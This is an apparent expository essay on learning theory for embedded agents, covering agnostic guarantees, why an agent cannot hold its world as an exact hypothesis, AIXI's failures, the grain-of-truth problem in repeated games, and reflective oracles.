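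Bayesian learners can therefore have guarantees even when all their hypotheses are false. The guarantee here holds for every sequence, so Kosoy's remark on AXRP that such guarantees need an ergodic environment does not apply to it. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of a research programme on alignment, is more careful, granting that classification, regression and online learning have a "rich theory of nonrealizable learning" and placing the gap in reinforcement learning.

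But the guarantee covers only total log loss, and it did not prevent the bad central forecasts in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiments. It also weakens for hypotheses with little prior weight, and in an infinite class most hypotheses must have very little. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) shows that for some classes no prior keeps the regret below a single constant for all members.

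### Where agnostic guarantees run out

A learner with small regret can still predict badly if the best expert is poor. If the best of 1000 experts is wrong 45% of the time, the bound for 10,000 rounds allows 4686 mistakes, hardly better than guessing. A larger set of experts may include a better one, and going from a thousand experts to a million raises the number of mistakes allowed beyond the best expert's only from 186 to 263. But the learner then has to track a million experts, which takes much more computation.

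The computation this requires can be prohibitive. If a perfect linear threshold exists, a learner can find one that fits the sample by solving a linear program, in time polynomial in the number of features and examples. Balcan and Haghtalab describe the case where the best threshold is only nearly perfect, for which Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra proved in 2009 that finding a threshold appreciably better than guessing is NP-hard, even with unlimited data. The problem is generally easier if the learner may return another kind of classifier, but Amit Daniely showed in 2016, under a further complexity assumption, that getting within a constant factor of the best threshold's error is still hard.

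These are worst-case results. If the best threshold's error is small enough, the learner can keep drawing small samples until one contains no errors, then solve the linear program on that sample. Efficient algorithms also exist for well-behaved inputs, such as normally distributed ones, if the required accuracy is fixed. The difficulty still matters for Kosoy's argument, which starts from learners with limited computing power. An agnostic guarantee does not require a true hypothesis, but a learner without enough computing power to simulate the world may also have too little to find the best approximation.

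The online bounds also require that the answers not depend on the learner's current prediction. Thomas Cover pointed out in 1965 that without this condition, the bounds fail even with two experts. If one expert always predicts 0, the other always predicts 1, and the right answer is always the opposite of the learner's prediction, then the learner is wrong in all T rounds, while one of the experts is wrong in at most half of them.

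Answers may depend on the learner's earlier predictions, but the benchmark is then less informative. Suppose a traffic forecaster's predictions lead drivers to choose other roads. A regret bound compares the forecaster with other methods on the traffic that occurred, not on the traffic that would have followed a different forecast. A weather forecaster can ignore this problem because forecasts do not change the weather, but an agent's actions affect nearly everything it observes, so agnostic bounds for agents need a different benchmark.

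### Hypotheses that allow several answers

Another approach is to make hypotheses weaker, so that one of them has a better chance of being true. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, gives the example of predicting a car's motion. The laws of physics and the car's design limit where it can be a moment from now, but they do not determine what the driver will do. A hypothesis h in this setting gives a set of permitted labels h(x) for each input x, without probabilities. The learner also answers with a set, A. If h* is the true hypothesis and y the label that occurs, the answer is correct when

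y ∈ A ⊆ h*(x).

The learner is overconfident if A leaves out the label that occurs, and underconfident if A includes a label that is not in h*(x). Without the second condition, the learner could always answer that any label might occur. But A need not equal h*(x), because some labels in h*(x) may never occur, and the learner could not discover them.

In ordinary online learning with a true hypothesis, the worst-case number of mistakes either stays bounded or grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Kosoy proves that ambiguous learning with finitely many labels has a third possibility, in which mistakes grow as √T, up to logarithmic factors. One class with this growth rate has a hypothesis for each whole number k, and that hypothesis requires the label to be 1 at k and allows either 0 or 1 everywhere else.

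To see where √T comes from, suppose an adversary repeatedly shows one number with the label 1. If the learner keeps answering {0, 1}, the number may turn out to be k, which would make all those answers underconfident. If the learner switches to {1}, the adversary can show it with the label 0 and move on to a new number. With √T numbers and up to √T appearances of each, the adversary can force about √T mistakes either way. A learner that switches after √T appearances makes at most about 2√T mistakes.

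Ambiguous hypotheses make realizability easier to achieve, since a true statement about the car need not include a model of the driver. But the theory still assumes that some hypothesis in the class is true. Kosoy leaves the non-realizable version open and reports that early attempts suggest "classical methods do not apply here". *List Online Classification* (Moran, Sharon and colleagues, 2023) gives agnostic bounds for learners that may answer with up to k labels, but it counts an answer as correct whenever it contains the label that occurs. Kosoy's second condition is harder to adapt, because without a true hypothesis, nothing defines which labels the learner should have ruled out.

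## Why an agent inside its world cannot have the true world as a hypothesis

Agnostic guarantees would matter less if designers could ensure that the hypothesis class contained the truth. There are three well-known arguments that they cannot, at least for a learner that is physically part of the world it is learning about. They concern the learner's memory, its computing power, and how the world can react to the learner's forecasts. The arguments rest on different premises and are not equally strong, though people often conflate them.

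*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game. The game affects him only through the screen, he affects it only through the buttons, and he can hold a model of the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no clearly defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. AIXI is an agent like Alexei. Any agent that someone builds will be more like Emmy, and the paper calls such agents embedded.

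### Size

The simplest argument has three premises:

1. The agent is a part of the world, and smaller than the whole.
2. An exact model of the world includes an exact model of the agent, and so of the model itself.
3. An exact model needs at least as much memory as the thing it models.

It follows that the model does not fit. "An agent can't fit inside its own head", as MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* puts it. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of the work on embedded agency began.)

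*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh et al., 2025) formalizes this by modelling the agent as a finite region of an unbounded computation. One of its examples is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that switch on and off depending on their eight neighbours. Life can simulate any computer, so a large enough pattern of cells could be an agent. A larger pattern gives the agent more memory, but there is always more grid outside it. Predicting a cell's state further ahead also takes more information. The state after one step depends on 9 cells, after two steps on 25, and after 100 steps on up to 40,401.

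Life also shows what is wrong with the premise about memory. Its whole rule is that a cell is on at the next step if three of its neighbours are on now, or if two are and the cell itself is on. If the grid started from a simple pattern, a short program describes its entire history exactly, including every agent that appears in it. Self-description is no obstacle either, since programs called quines print their own source code.

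A counting argument remains. An agent with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states, and a world with N bits has 2ᴺ, so the agent can have a separate description for at most one in 2ᴺ⁻ⁿ of the world's possible states. If the agent has 10 bits and the world has 20, that is one state in 1024. Whether the actual world is among the describable ones depends on how regular it is. Demski and Garrabrant accept this, and say that a small agent might know the true physics and initial conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly.

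### Computing power

Working out consequences is the subject of a better argument, which Gelb calls irreflexivity in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. Its premises are about computation:

1. To update its weights, a Bayesian learner calculates the probability that each hypothesis gave to the latest observation.
2. The learner therefore does more computation than any one of its hypotheses requires.
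3. The world runs the learner, along with everything else, so an exact simulation of the world takes at least as much computation as the learner does.

Suppose a learner has 1000 hypotheses, and each uses its full limit of a million steps per observation. The learner then needs about a billion steps per observation. Because the learner is part of its world, an exact simulation of that world has to reproduce those billion steps, a thousand times more than any hypothesis is allowed. Raising the limit does not help, because the number of steps the learner needs grows in the same proportion. A wasteful learner might have a faster equivalent that could be simulated instead, but there is no reason to expect such a shortcut for an efficient one. On AXRP, Kosoy said that "the agent just is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space".

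An agent that acts also has to plan, which is usually harder than simulating its environment. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy gives the example of partially observable Markov decision processes, which are environments with hidden states. Simulating one takes polynomial time, but finding a nearly optimal policy for it is PSPACE-hard, and therefore at least as hard as any problem in NP. Planning is sometimes easier than simulating. If a screen shows digits that are very hard to compute, but the reward depends only on pressing the green button, the best policy is trivial.

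The "dogmatic belief" that Kosoy described follows from irreflexivity. A learner can only work with hypotheses of low computational complexity, and its prior puts all its weight on them. It therefore gives probability one to the claim that the world is computationally simple. Since that claim is false, Kosoy said, "it's not surprising you run into trouble". Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked whether a learner could instead put a prior over a wide set of distributions. Kosoy answered that averaging over the set just produces another single distribution, which the learner can also compute. For example, a stream of bits might have a 0 in every second place and use the other places to record which computer programs eventually halt, which no program can work out in general. A Bayesian can learn the zeros but must also make definite forecasts about the other bits. If it treats them as flips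 of a fair coin, it is certain that half of them will be ones in the long run, whether or not that is true.

This accurately describes what a Bayesian prior implies about the world, but it overstates how certain the practical harm is. Demski and Garrabrant caution against reading AIXI as an agent that assumes a computable world, because its log loss stays within a constant of every computable predictor's in any world. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, distinguishes converging to the true probabilities from doing about as well as any available method. False certainty about complexity rules out a general guarantee of convergence, but the guarantee of doing about as well as any available method still holds. Problems arise when a learner needs more than low log loss. Demski and Garrabrant mention calibrated probabilities, estimates of hidden variables and knowledge of what causes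 what, and they add that the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume that the truth is in the hypothesis class.

### Diagonalization

Suppose a cartographer is mapping a road that is still under construction, and the builders will look at the map and build the road somewhere else. No map of the road can be accurate, however large it is. Demski and Garrabrant use this example to show that some worlds change in response to an agent's model of them.

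The same thing can happen with bits. Let p be any computable predictor, meaning a program that reads the bits so far and returns a probability that the next one is 1. Now build a sequence as follows:

1. Run p on the bits so far.
2. If p gives 1 a probability above one half, add a 0. Otherwise add a 1.
3. Go back to step 1.

The same construction showed earlier why every learner fails somewhere. Here p is a program, so the procedure is also a program and the sequence it generates is computable. Therefore, no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

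With Laplace's rule of succession as p, the first forecast is 1/2, so the first bit is 1. The next forecasts are 2/3, 1/2 and 3/5, which give 0, 1 and 0. Continuing in this way produces the alternating sequence 101010…, which the rule never learns to predict. A designer could add alternation to the hypothesis class, but the resulting learner would be a new program, and the procedure would build a different sequence for it.

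Generating the sequence also takes little more than running the predictor. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, points out that the sequence's program is only a constant number of bits longer than the predictor's, so a predictor able to learn every sequence with a program of up to n bits must be at least about n bits long. (About n + 2 log₂ n bits are enough, so for n = 1000 the smallest such predictor has between roughly 1000 and 1020 bits, give or take a constant.) The same holds for time and memory, since flipping a bit uses almost none of either. A learner that takes one second per forecast will fail on some process that takes barely more than one second per bit. Any world with room for the learner and a little extra hardware could contain such a process.

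Hilary Putnam published the argument in 1963 as an objection to Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) reconstructs it. Putnam required an ideal learning rule to be computable. He also required that, if the data follow any computable pattern, the probability the rule gives to the next instance should eventually rise above one half and stay there. The diagonal sequence shows that no rule can meet both requirements. Putnam thought that scientists avoid the problem by proposing theories and keeping the first one that fits all the data. Sterkenburg replies that this succeeds only if someone proposes the right theory, and that the diagonal argument applies equally to any fully specified method of this kind.

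*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) applies a similar idea to calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other figure. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a Bayesian forecaster is certain of being calibrated in the long run. For any prior, Oakes describes a climate in which the forecaster is not calibrated. When the forecast is x, the real chance of rain is x + ½ if x is at most ½, and 1 − x if it is higher. It then rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast and on 20% of the days with an 80% forecast, and no forecast ever equals the real chance of rain. The jump at ½ is essential, because if the chance of rain varied continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast would equal it.

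Dawid concluded in a comment published alongside Oakes's paper that there is "no universal algorithm" for induction (quoted in Sterkenburg). According to Legg, Dawid also observed that a forecasting system for a family of distributions must be more complex than one for any single member, which is an early form of irreflexivity.

### AIXI is not in its own class

Solomonoff induction learns every computable sequence, so by the diagonal argument it cannot be computable. This is because no program can list exactly the computable sequence models, since there is no general way to compute which programs will keep producing output. A world containing a Solomonoff predictor may therefore not be computable either. If each bit in that world is the one to which the predictor assigns lower probability, the true sequence lies outside the predictor's hypothesis class. AIXI has the same problem, because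 its hypotheses are computable environments and an environment containing another AIXI may not be computable.

Adding computing power does not remove the mismatch. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, explain that the predictor needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a program ever stops. But an ordinary halting oracle can answer questions only about programs that do not use one themselves. They avoid this limit with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. Reducing computing power does not help either. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that a computable approximation is itself a computable predictor, so it has its own diagonal sequence. Defending Solomonoff induction on the grounds that it converges on every computable sequence therefore does not justify any predictor that runs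 on a computer.

A natural repair is to let AIXI treat its own actions as part of the data. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyse this variant, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. It applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole sequence of actions and percepts (observations paired with rewards). AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so its hypothesis class does not contain the true history. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee for the actions, so they assumed the worst about them.

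They then tested the mixture on nearly the simplest possible environment, in which each percept copies the action just taken. For some action sequences, the mixture's probability for the correct percept does not converge to 1, and its probability for the whole series of percepts shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI, which takes its actions as given, has copying as one of its hypotheses, so its probability for the whole series never falls below a fixed positive number. Joint AIXI does worse because a hypothesis can gain weight by predicting actions well, even if it predicts percepts poorly.

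Solomonoff's mixture includes programs that may stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next symbol can sum to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter also show that if joint AIXI rescales these probabilities to sum to 1 at every step, it learns any deterministic environment in the class, whatever the actions are. Nobody knows whether this extends to environments with randomness. They have proved that learning can fail when the agent's behaviour lies outside the class, but nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose the action sequences that cause this failure.

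Some problems of embedded agents have little to do with computing power. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. A robot running AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time intending to behave properly, because AIXI plans its actions and does not predict them. A faster processor would not help, because AIXI has no hypothesis under which it fails to carry out its own decisions.

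### Hypotheses that a learner can name but not run

Irreflexivity assumes that a learner has to run its hypotheses. A commenter on Gelb's post gave a counterexample in which someone labels graphs (networks of points and lines) with whole numbers. Under one hypothesis, the label is the size of the largest clique, a set of points that are all connected to one another. Under the other, it is the size of the largest independent set, in which no two points are connected. Both numbers are NP-hard to compute, so an efficient learner has no feasible way to evaluate either hypothesis on large graphs in general. But if the learner can choose which graph to ask about, it can pick one with ten points that are all connected to one another. The label is then 10 under the clique hypothesis and 1 under the other, so one question is enough to tell them apart. The commenter concluded that the difficulty of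 learning depends on the class as a whole and not on how hard each hypothesis is to compute.

Kosoy granted the point but called it "mostly immaterial", because outside contrived examples a class is rarely feasible to learn if some of its hypotheses are infeasible to evaluate. This is a judgement rather than a theorem, but the example gives it some support. The example works because its two hypotheses were chosen to disagree on a question whose answer is easy to calculate under both. A class broad enough for an unknown world would need similar questions for a vast number of rival hypotheses. Even after identifying the rule, the learner still cannot predict the label of a large, irregular graph. Irreflexivity therefore shows that a learner cannot, in general, exactly forecast a world it cannot simulate, but it does not prove that the learner can never identify that world.

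A more general way around the argument is to refer to a program without running it. The sentence "the world runs program p" is short even if p takes longer than the age of the universe to run. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considers agents that can run programs and watch their output as well as act on the outside world. Such an agent can hold this sentence as a hypothesis, and Kosoy concedes that if the world is computable, the agent can describe it exactly "modulo uncertainty about computations". This refutes the size argument and means that a learner need not assume the world has low computational complexity.

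The difficulty is then computing what p predicts. Suppose p needs a trillion steps per observation and the learner can run only a million. The learner does not know what probability p gave to today's observation, so it cannot tell how much weight p deserves. It needs probabilities for the outputs of programs it has not run, which is the problem logical induction addresses. Kosoy notes that this setting is itself non-realizable, because the full truth about what programs output is uncomputable. The complexity argument therefore still holds in a different form, because a learner that can name the true world still cannot have an exact and usable model of it.

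Naming programs does not avoid the diagonal argument. A learner could be told that the next bit will be whichever one it considers less likely, with ties going to 1. This statement is short, exact and true, but to use it the learner would have to know its forecast before making it. Any forecast it makes will give the correct bit a probability of at most one half.

### Good enough models

Many learners don't need a hypothesis that is exactly true. Meteorologists leave their own computers out of their models of the atmosphere, and this doesn't make their forecasts worse. Legg gives an extreme example, a predictor that always says 0. It eventually predicts correctly on every sequence that ends in an endless run of zeros, even if the beginning is far more complex than the predictor. The size and complexity arguments show at most that every hypothesis is slightly wrong. They put no lower limit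 on the error, so they are little reason for concern when a learner has a good approximation and a suitable agnostic guarantee.

Approximation does not answer the diagonal argument, because the learner's error on the diagonal sequence is as large as if it guessed at random, even though a perfect predictor exists. But the argument shows only that each learner has some computable sequence it cannot learn, not that its own world produces that sequence. Carnap made a similar reply to Putnam, whose example of a computable pattern was a series with red in every prime-numbered place. Carnap said that no physicist would seriously consider such a law.

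The reply is reasonable for physics. Except by coincidence, a world follows the diagonal sequence only if something in it has access to the learner's forecasts, or a copy of its program, and does the opposite of what the learner predicts. A storm doesn't do this, but an opponent at rock-paper-scissors who has studied the learner's play will try to.

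## The grain-of-truth problem in games between learners

Two learners who play a game against each other repeatedly are part of each other's environment. If one of them predicts the other's next move and exploits it, the other has a reason to move differently. Whether Bayesian players can still learn to predict each other depends largely on whether their beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning positive weight on the strategies the others really use. (Game theorists call a policy a strategy.)

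A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can raise it by more than ε this way. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point to the other if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal probabilities, because an opponent could exploit any other strategy.

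### Learning to play an equilibrium

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved that Bayesian players can learn to play an approximate Nash equilibrium. The players repeat the same game forever. Each knows their own payoffs, sees all past moves, and plays a best response to their beliefs about the others' strategies, which they assume are independent of one another. They need not know the others' payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

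Let μ be the probability distribution over infinite histories that results from the players' actual strategies. Let μᵢ be the distribution that player i expects, given i's own strategy and beliefs. The theorem requires μ to be absolutely continuous with respect to every μᵢ, so any event to which some player assigns probability zero must also have probability zero under μ. A grain of truth is enough to satisfy this condition.

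The conclusion is that for every ε > 0, with μ-probability 1, there is a time after which play is ε-close to that of some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Roughly, ε-close means that future histories have nearly the same probabilities under actual play and equilibrium play, apart from a set of histories with probability below ε.

The proof relies mainly on Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on merging, which implies that each player's forecasts of the whole future of the game eventually become almost correct. Each player is then playing a best response to nearly correct beliefs, which is almost the definition of a Nash equilibrium. But players may still be wrong about moves nobody makes. For instance, someone may cooperate forever out of fear of a punishment that would never have come. Kalai and Lehrer address this by changing the strategies at histories that play does not reach, so that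 the feared punishment would be carried out. This leaves the actual course of play almost unchanged.

### A class that works

Kalai and Lehrer's example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With Leike's payoffs, each player gets 3/4 per round if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Let g_t be the strategy of cooperating until round t or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and defecting from then on. The class contains g₀, g₁, g₂ and so on, and also g_∞, which never defects first.

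Suppose a player is certain that the opponent uses some strategy from this class. After either player has defected, the opponent will defect forever, and the best response is to defect too. The player therefore only has to choose when to defect first, if ever, and each choice corresponds to one of the strategies g_t. So the class contains a best response whatever weights the player puts on its strategies.

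The weights determine which one. Putting off defection by one round lowers a player's payoff by 1/4 now, whatever the opponent does. It raises the next round's payoff by 3/4 if the opponent cooperates in both rounds, and by nothing otherwise. With discount factor γ, waiting is worthwhile whenever the probability that the opponent cooperates in both rounds is above 1/(3γ), which is 0.37 for γ = 0.9. If both players start with a weight of 0.4 on g_∞, this condition always holds, because the weight on g_∞ never falls as long as the opponent cooperates. Both then cooperate forever, and each had given the other's actual strategy a weight of 0.4.

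However, Leike points out that the class no longer contains the best responses if one adds tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Suppose a player with γ = 0.9 is about 90% sure that the opponent always defects and gives nearly all the remaining weight to tit-for-tat. The best plan is to defect in the first round and, if the opponent cooperated, to cooperate from the second round on, accepting one round of retaliation. No strategy in the enlarged class does this, since tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and none of the others returns to cooperation after defecting.

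### Why broader beliefs fail

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that in many repeated games, if players have sufficiently diverse beliefs and respond optimally to them, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain would not occur.

Nachbar's 1996 working paper of the same title gives an example in matching pennies. Each player thinks that the other will always show heads, always show tails, or toss a fair coin every round, and gives all three some weight. One best response for the matcher is to copy the opponent's first move in every later round, and one for the other player is to show the opposite of the matcher's first move in every later round. Neither strategy is among the three that the players consider possible.

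Suppose both players show heads in the first round, and from then on the matcher shows heads and the opponent shows tails. After two rounds, the matcher has seen heads followed by tails. This rules out both constant strategies, so the matcher is certain that the opponent is tossing a coin. Given that belief, all moves are equally good, so the matcher may as well keep showing heads, and loses every round after the first. Even a thousand tails in a row would not change the matcher's mind, because no other hypothesis is left.

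A larger class would include the pattern that fooled the matcher, but the same problem returns. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, considers three properties that one might want a class of strategies to have:

- Learnability: if both players use strategies from the class, each comes to forecast the other's next move accurately in nearly all rounds.
- Consistency: the class contains at least approximately best responses to both players' beliefs.
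- Diversity: the class includes simple variants of its members, such as a strategy that does the opposite of another. For each strategy that randomizes, it also includes a deterministic one that picks only moves to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.

No class has all three properties in matching pennies, however patient the players are. Take any deterministic strategy s that the matcher might use. By diversity, the opponent's part of the class contains an "evil twin" of s, which predicts the next move of s and plays the opposite. If the opponent used the evil twin, the matcher would, by learnability, come to expect to lose almost every round. Tossing a coin would then be better than continuing with s, so s cannot have been a best response to the matcher's beliefs. Randomizing does not help, because if a randomizing strategy is a best response, then so is every deterministic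 strategy that picks only moves to which it gives positive probability, and the class contains one of those.

The diversity condition is mild. The set of strategies that remember only the last k rounds satisfies it, as do the set that a finite machine can carry out and the set of all computable strategies, with or without coin tosses. Making the class more complex does not help, because the best responses become more complex too. Similarly, Dawid observed that a forecasting system for a family of distributions is more complex than any member of the family. The result covers any game in which the most a player can guarantee with a fixed move (−1 in matching pennies) is less than the lowest payoff the opponent can hold them to (0). If players are impatient enough, it covers every game in which neither player has a move that is always at least as good as the others. The prisoner's dilemma is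 not such a game, since an impatient player can simply defect.

Nachbar allows that Bayesian players can learn if their beliefs are partly coordinated before play begins, but then learning no longer fully explains how they reach an equilibrium. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that the learnability requirement is too strong, because players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every strategy in the class. With this weaker requirement, rational learning is possible in many of the games that Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games. This narrows the result considerably but leaves open which beliefs players could reasonably start with.

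### When payoffs are private

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) obtained a negative result without any condition on the players' beliefs. They start from a two-player zero-sum game like matching pennies, in which every equilibrium gives all moves positive probability. Before play begins, they add a small random amount, drawn once from a continuous distribution, to each payoff. Each player sees only their own payoffs. The players optimize perfectly, with any discount factors below 1, and may use any learning rule based on the moves they observe. A player learns to predict the other if the average squared error of their forecasts for the next round tends to zero. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other and play never settles near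 a Nash equilibrium.

The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. Suppose the matcher's opponent gets 1.03 for winning with tails, 1 for winning with heads and −1 for losing. This player is indifferent between the two moves only if the forecast probability that the matcher shows heads is exactly 2/4.03, or about 0.4963. At any other forecast, one move is strictly better and the player chooses it for certain. The forecast depends only on the history, and there are countably many finite histories, so a learning rule can produce only countably many forecasts. If the payoffs are drawn at random, the chance that they make a player indifferent at one of these forecasts is zero. So with probability 1, both players choose a definite move in every round. If both forecasts were accurate, the player about to lose would know it and switch, so in every round at least one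 forecast must be badly wrong.

Patient players could use more elaborate strategies, but Foster and Young show that accurate prediction would still require both to randomize for many rounds in a row, which again has probability zero. Together with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, this means that in such games the players' beliefs almost never all contain a grain of truth.

The argument's weakness is that it assumes perfect optimization. A player willing to give up a thousandth of a point could toss a coin without being exactly indifferent between the two actions. Foster and Young's later paper, *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003), relaxes the assumption in this way by using players who are almost rational. They test their hypotheses about one another against recent play, replace those that fail and play approximately best replies. Nachbar's theorem also covers players who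 settle for slightly less than the optimum, so it does not have this weakness.

### Playing well without predicting

A player might not need to predict the opponent. In fictitious play, a simple learning rule, each player responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past moves as if the opponent were tossing a biased coin. In matching pennies, the long-run frequencies approach 50:50 although neither player randomizes or predicts the other's next move. Foster and Young acknowledge that such players' average play can look like an equilibrium to an observer.

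Agnostic guarantees strengthen this objection. Suppose the matcher uses the exponential weights algorithm with two experts, "always heads" and "always tails". One of them is right in at least half the rounds, so over 10,000 rounds the matcher expects to lose at most 5059 times, whatever the opponent does. The Bayesian matcher in Nachbar's example loses 9999 times. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 2000 that slightly more demanding but still simple rules can ensure that a player would not have gained noticeably, on average, by replacing every use of one move with another. If all players in a repeated game use such rules, the long-run frequencies of their joint moves approach the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, something like a traffic light recommends a move to each player, and nobody gains by disobeying if the others obey.

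Learners without a grain of truth therefore need not play badly against each other. But regret ignores how the opponent would have reacted to different moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 1/4 more than cooperating against either move, so each act of cooperation adds 1/4 to a player's regret. A player whose average regret tends to zero must therefore defect in nearly all rounds. Two such players earn about 1/4 per round, while the two Bayesians who gave g_∞ a weight of 0.4 earn 3/4. To do as well, a learner has to consider how the other player would respond, which requires beliefs about strategies.

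### The general problem

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, define the requirement for any number of players and for games that need not repeat. Let Π be a class of policies and G a class of games. From player i's point of view, the environment is the game together with the other players' policies. Let ξᵢ be the Bayesian mixture that describes i's beliefs about this environment. Then Π and G contain a strong grain of truth if, for every player i:

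1. Whichever game from G the players face and whichever policies from Π the others use, the resulting environment has positive weight in ξᵢ.
2. Some Bayes-optimal policy for ξᵢ is itself in Π.

A weaker version replaces positive weight with absolute continuity, which is enough for Kalai and Lehrer's theorem.

Very small classes can meet both conditions. For a single known game, each player can consider only the strategies in a given Nash equilibrium, but then the players have nothing to learn. The class of all policies fails the first condition because it is too large for any prior to cover. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class that meets both conditions. Leike credits this formulation to a list of open questions that Hutter published in 2009.

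For AIXI, the problem is whether several such agents can have accurate beliefs about one another. The obvious candidate for Π is the class of all computable policies, but it does not contain AIXI's own policy. Leike proves this by applying the diagonal argument to actions. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. Another program could then run an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 at every step after the agent first does anything else. This environment would be computable, so AIXI would give it some positive weight w. AIXI would follow its own policy there, receive reward 0 at every step and learn to expect it, until its expected future reward was below w, on a scale where receiving 1 forever is worth 1. But every reward so far would match this environment, so its weight would still be at least w, and deviating would be worth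 at least w. AIXI would therefore deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

Adding AIXI's policy to the class does not solve the problem by itself, because the best responses to beliefs over the larger class may be even harder to compute. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructed the first class that contains every computable policy and the relevant Bayes-optimal ones. Wyeth and colleagues later corrected and extended this result.

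## Reflective oracles and priors that contain their own users

Two players who try to predict each other by simulation never finish, because the first has to simulate the second simulating the first, and so on. Leike and colleagues avoid this regress with a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about programs without running them, even if those programs consult the same device. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced such oracles in 2015.

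### Asking a program about itself

A query to the oracle consists of a program T, an input x and a rational number p between 0 and 1. It asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. T may toss coins and may query the oracle itself. The oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, sometimes at random. In the definition that Wyeth and colleagues use, an oracle is reflective if for every T and x there is a number q with

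P(T outputs 1) ≤ q ≤ 1 − P(T outputs 0),

such that the oracle always answers yes if p < q and always answers no if p > q. If p = q, it may give either answer, with any fixed probability.

If T always outputs 0 or 1, then q is the probability that it outputs 1. The two bounds differ only if T sometimes fails to produce an output. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. Then q can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5, and the oracle treats T as a program that outputs 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise.

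Such an oracle avoids the contradiction in the diagonal argument because it may answer at random when the probability in question equals the threshold. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with probability above one half, and then does the opposite. (It can ask this because programs can obtain their own source code.) If the oracle answers yes with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If r is below one half, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle must always answer yes, which makes r equal to 1. If r is above one half, the oracle must always answer no, which makes r equal to 0. The only consistent value is r = ½, where the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half and the oracle may answer at random. If the program asked about a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the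 time.

The program could try to measure q more precisely by asking about ½, then about ¼ or ¾ depending on the answer, and so on. Twenty queries locate q to within one part in a million. But if q is exactly ½, the first answer is random and the later ones close in on ½ from whichever side the first indicated, so the program can't confirm that q is exactly ½, however many queries it makes.

### Why such an oracle exists

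A reflective oracle has to be consistent about all programs at once, including programs that ask about one another. The existence proof begins with an arbitrary candidate, which lists a probability for every oracle answer and for every program's output. Any candidate can then be revised in two ways:

1. Replace each oracle answer with what the listed output probabilities require. This is yes if the output probability is above the threshold, no if it is below, and any probability of yes if the two are equal.
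2. Update each program's output probabilities by one step of its computation, using the listed answers wherever the program queries the oracle.

A reflective oracle is a candidate that is one of its own permitted revisions. Ky Fan's 1952 extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to infinitely many dimensions guarantees that one exists. The theorem requires that any average of two permitted revisions also be permitted, and allowing random answers at the threshold ensures this. Without them, the program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts would have no consistent answer. John Nash used Kakutani's finite-dimensional theorem to prove that games have equilibria, in which players may also need to randomize.

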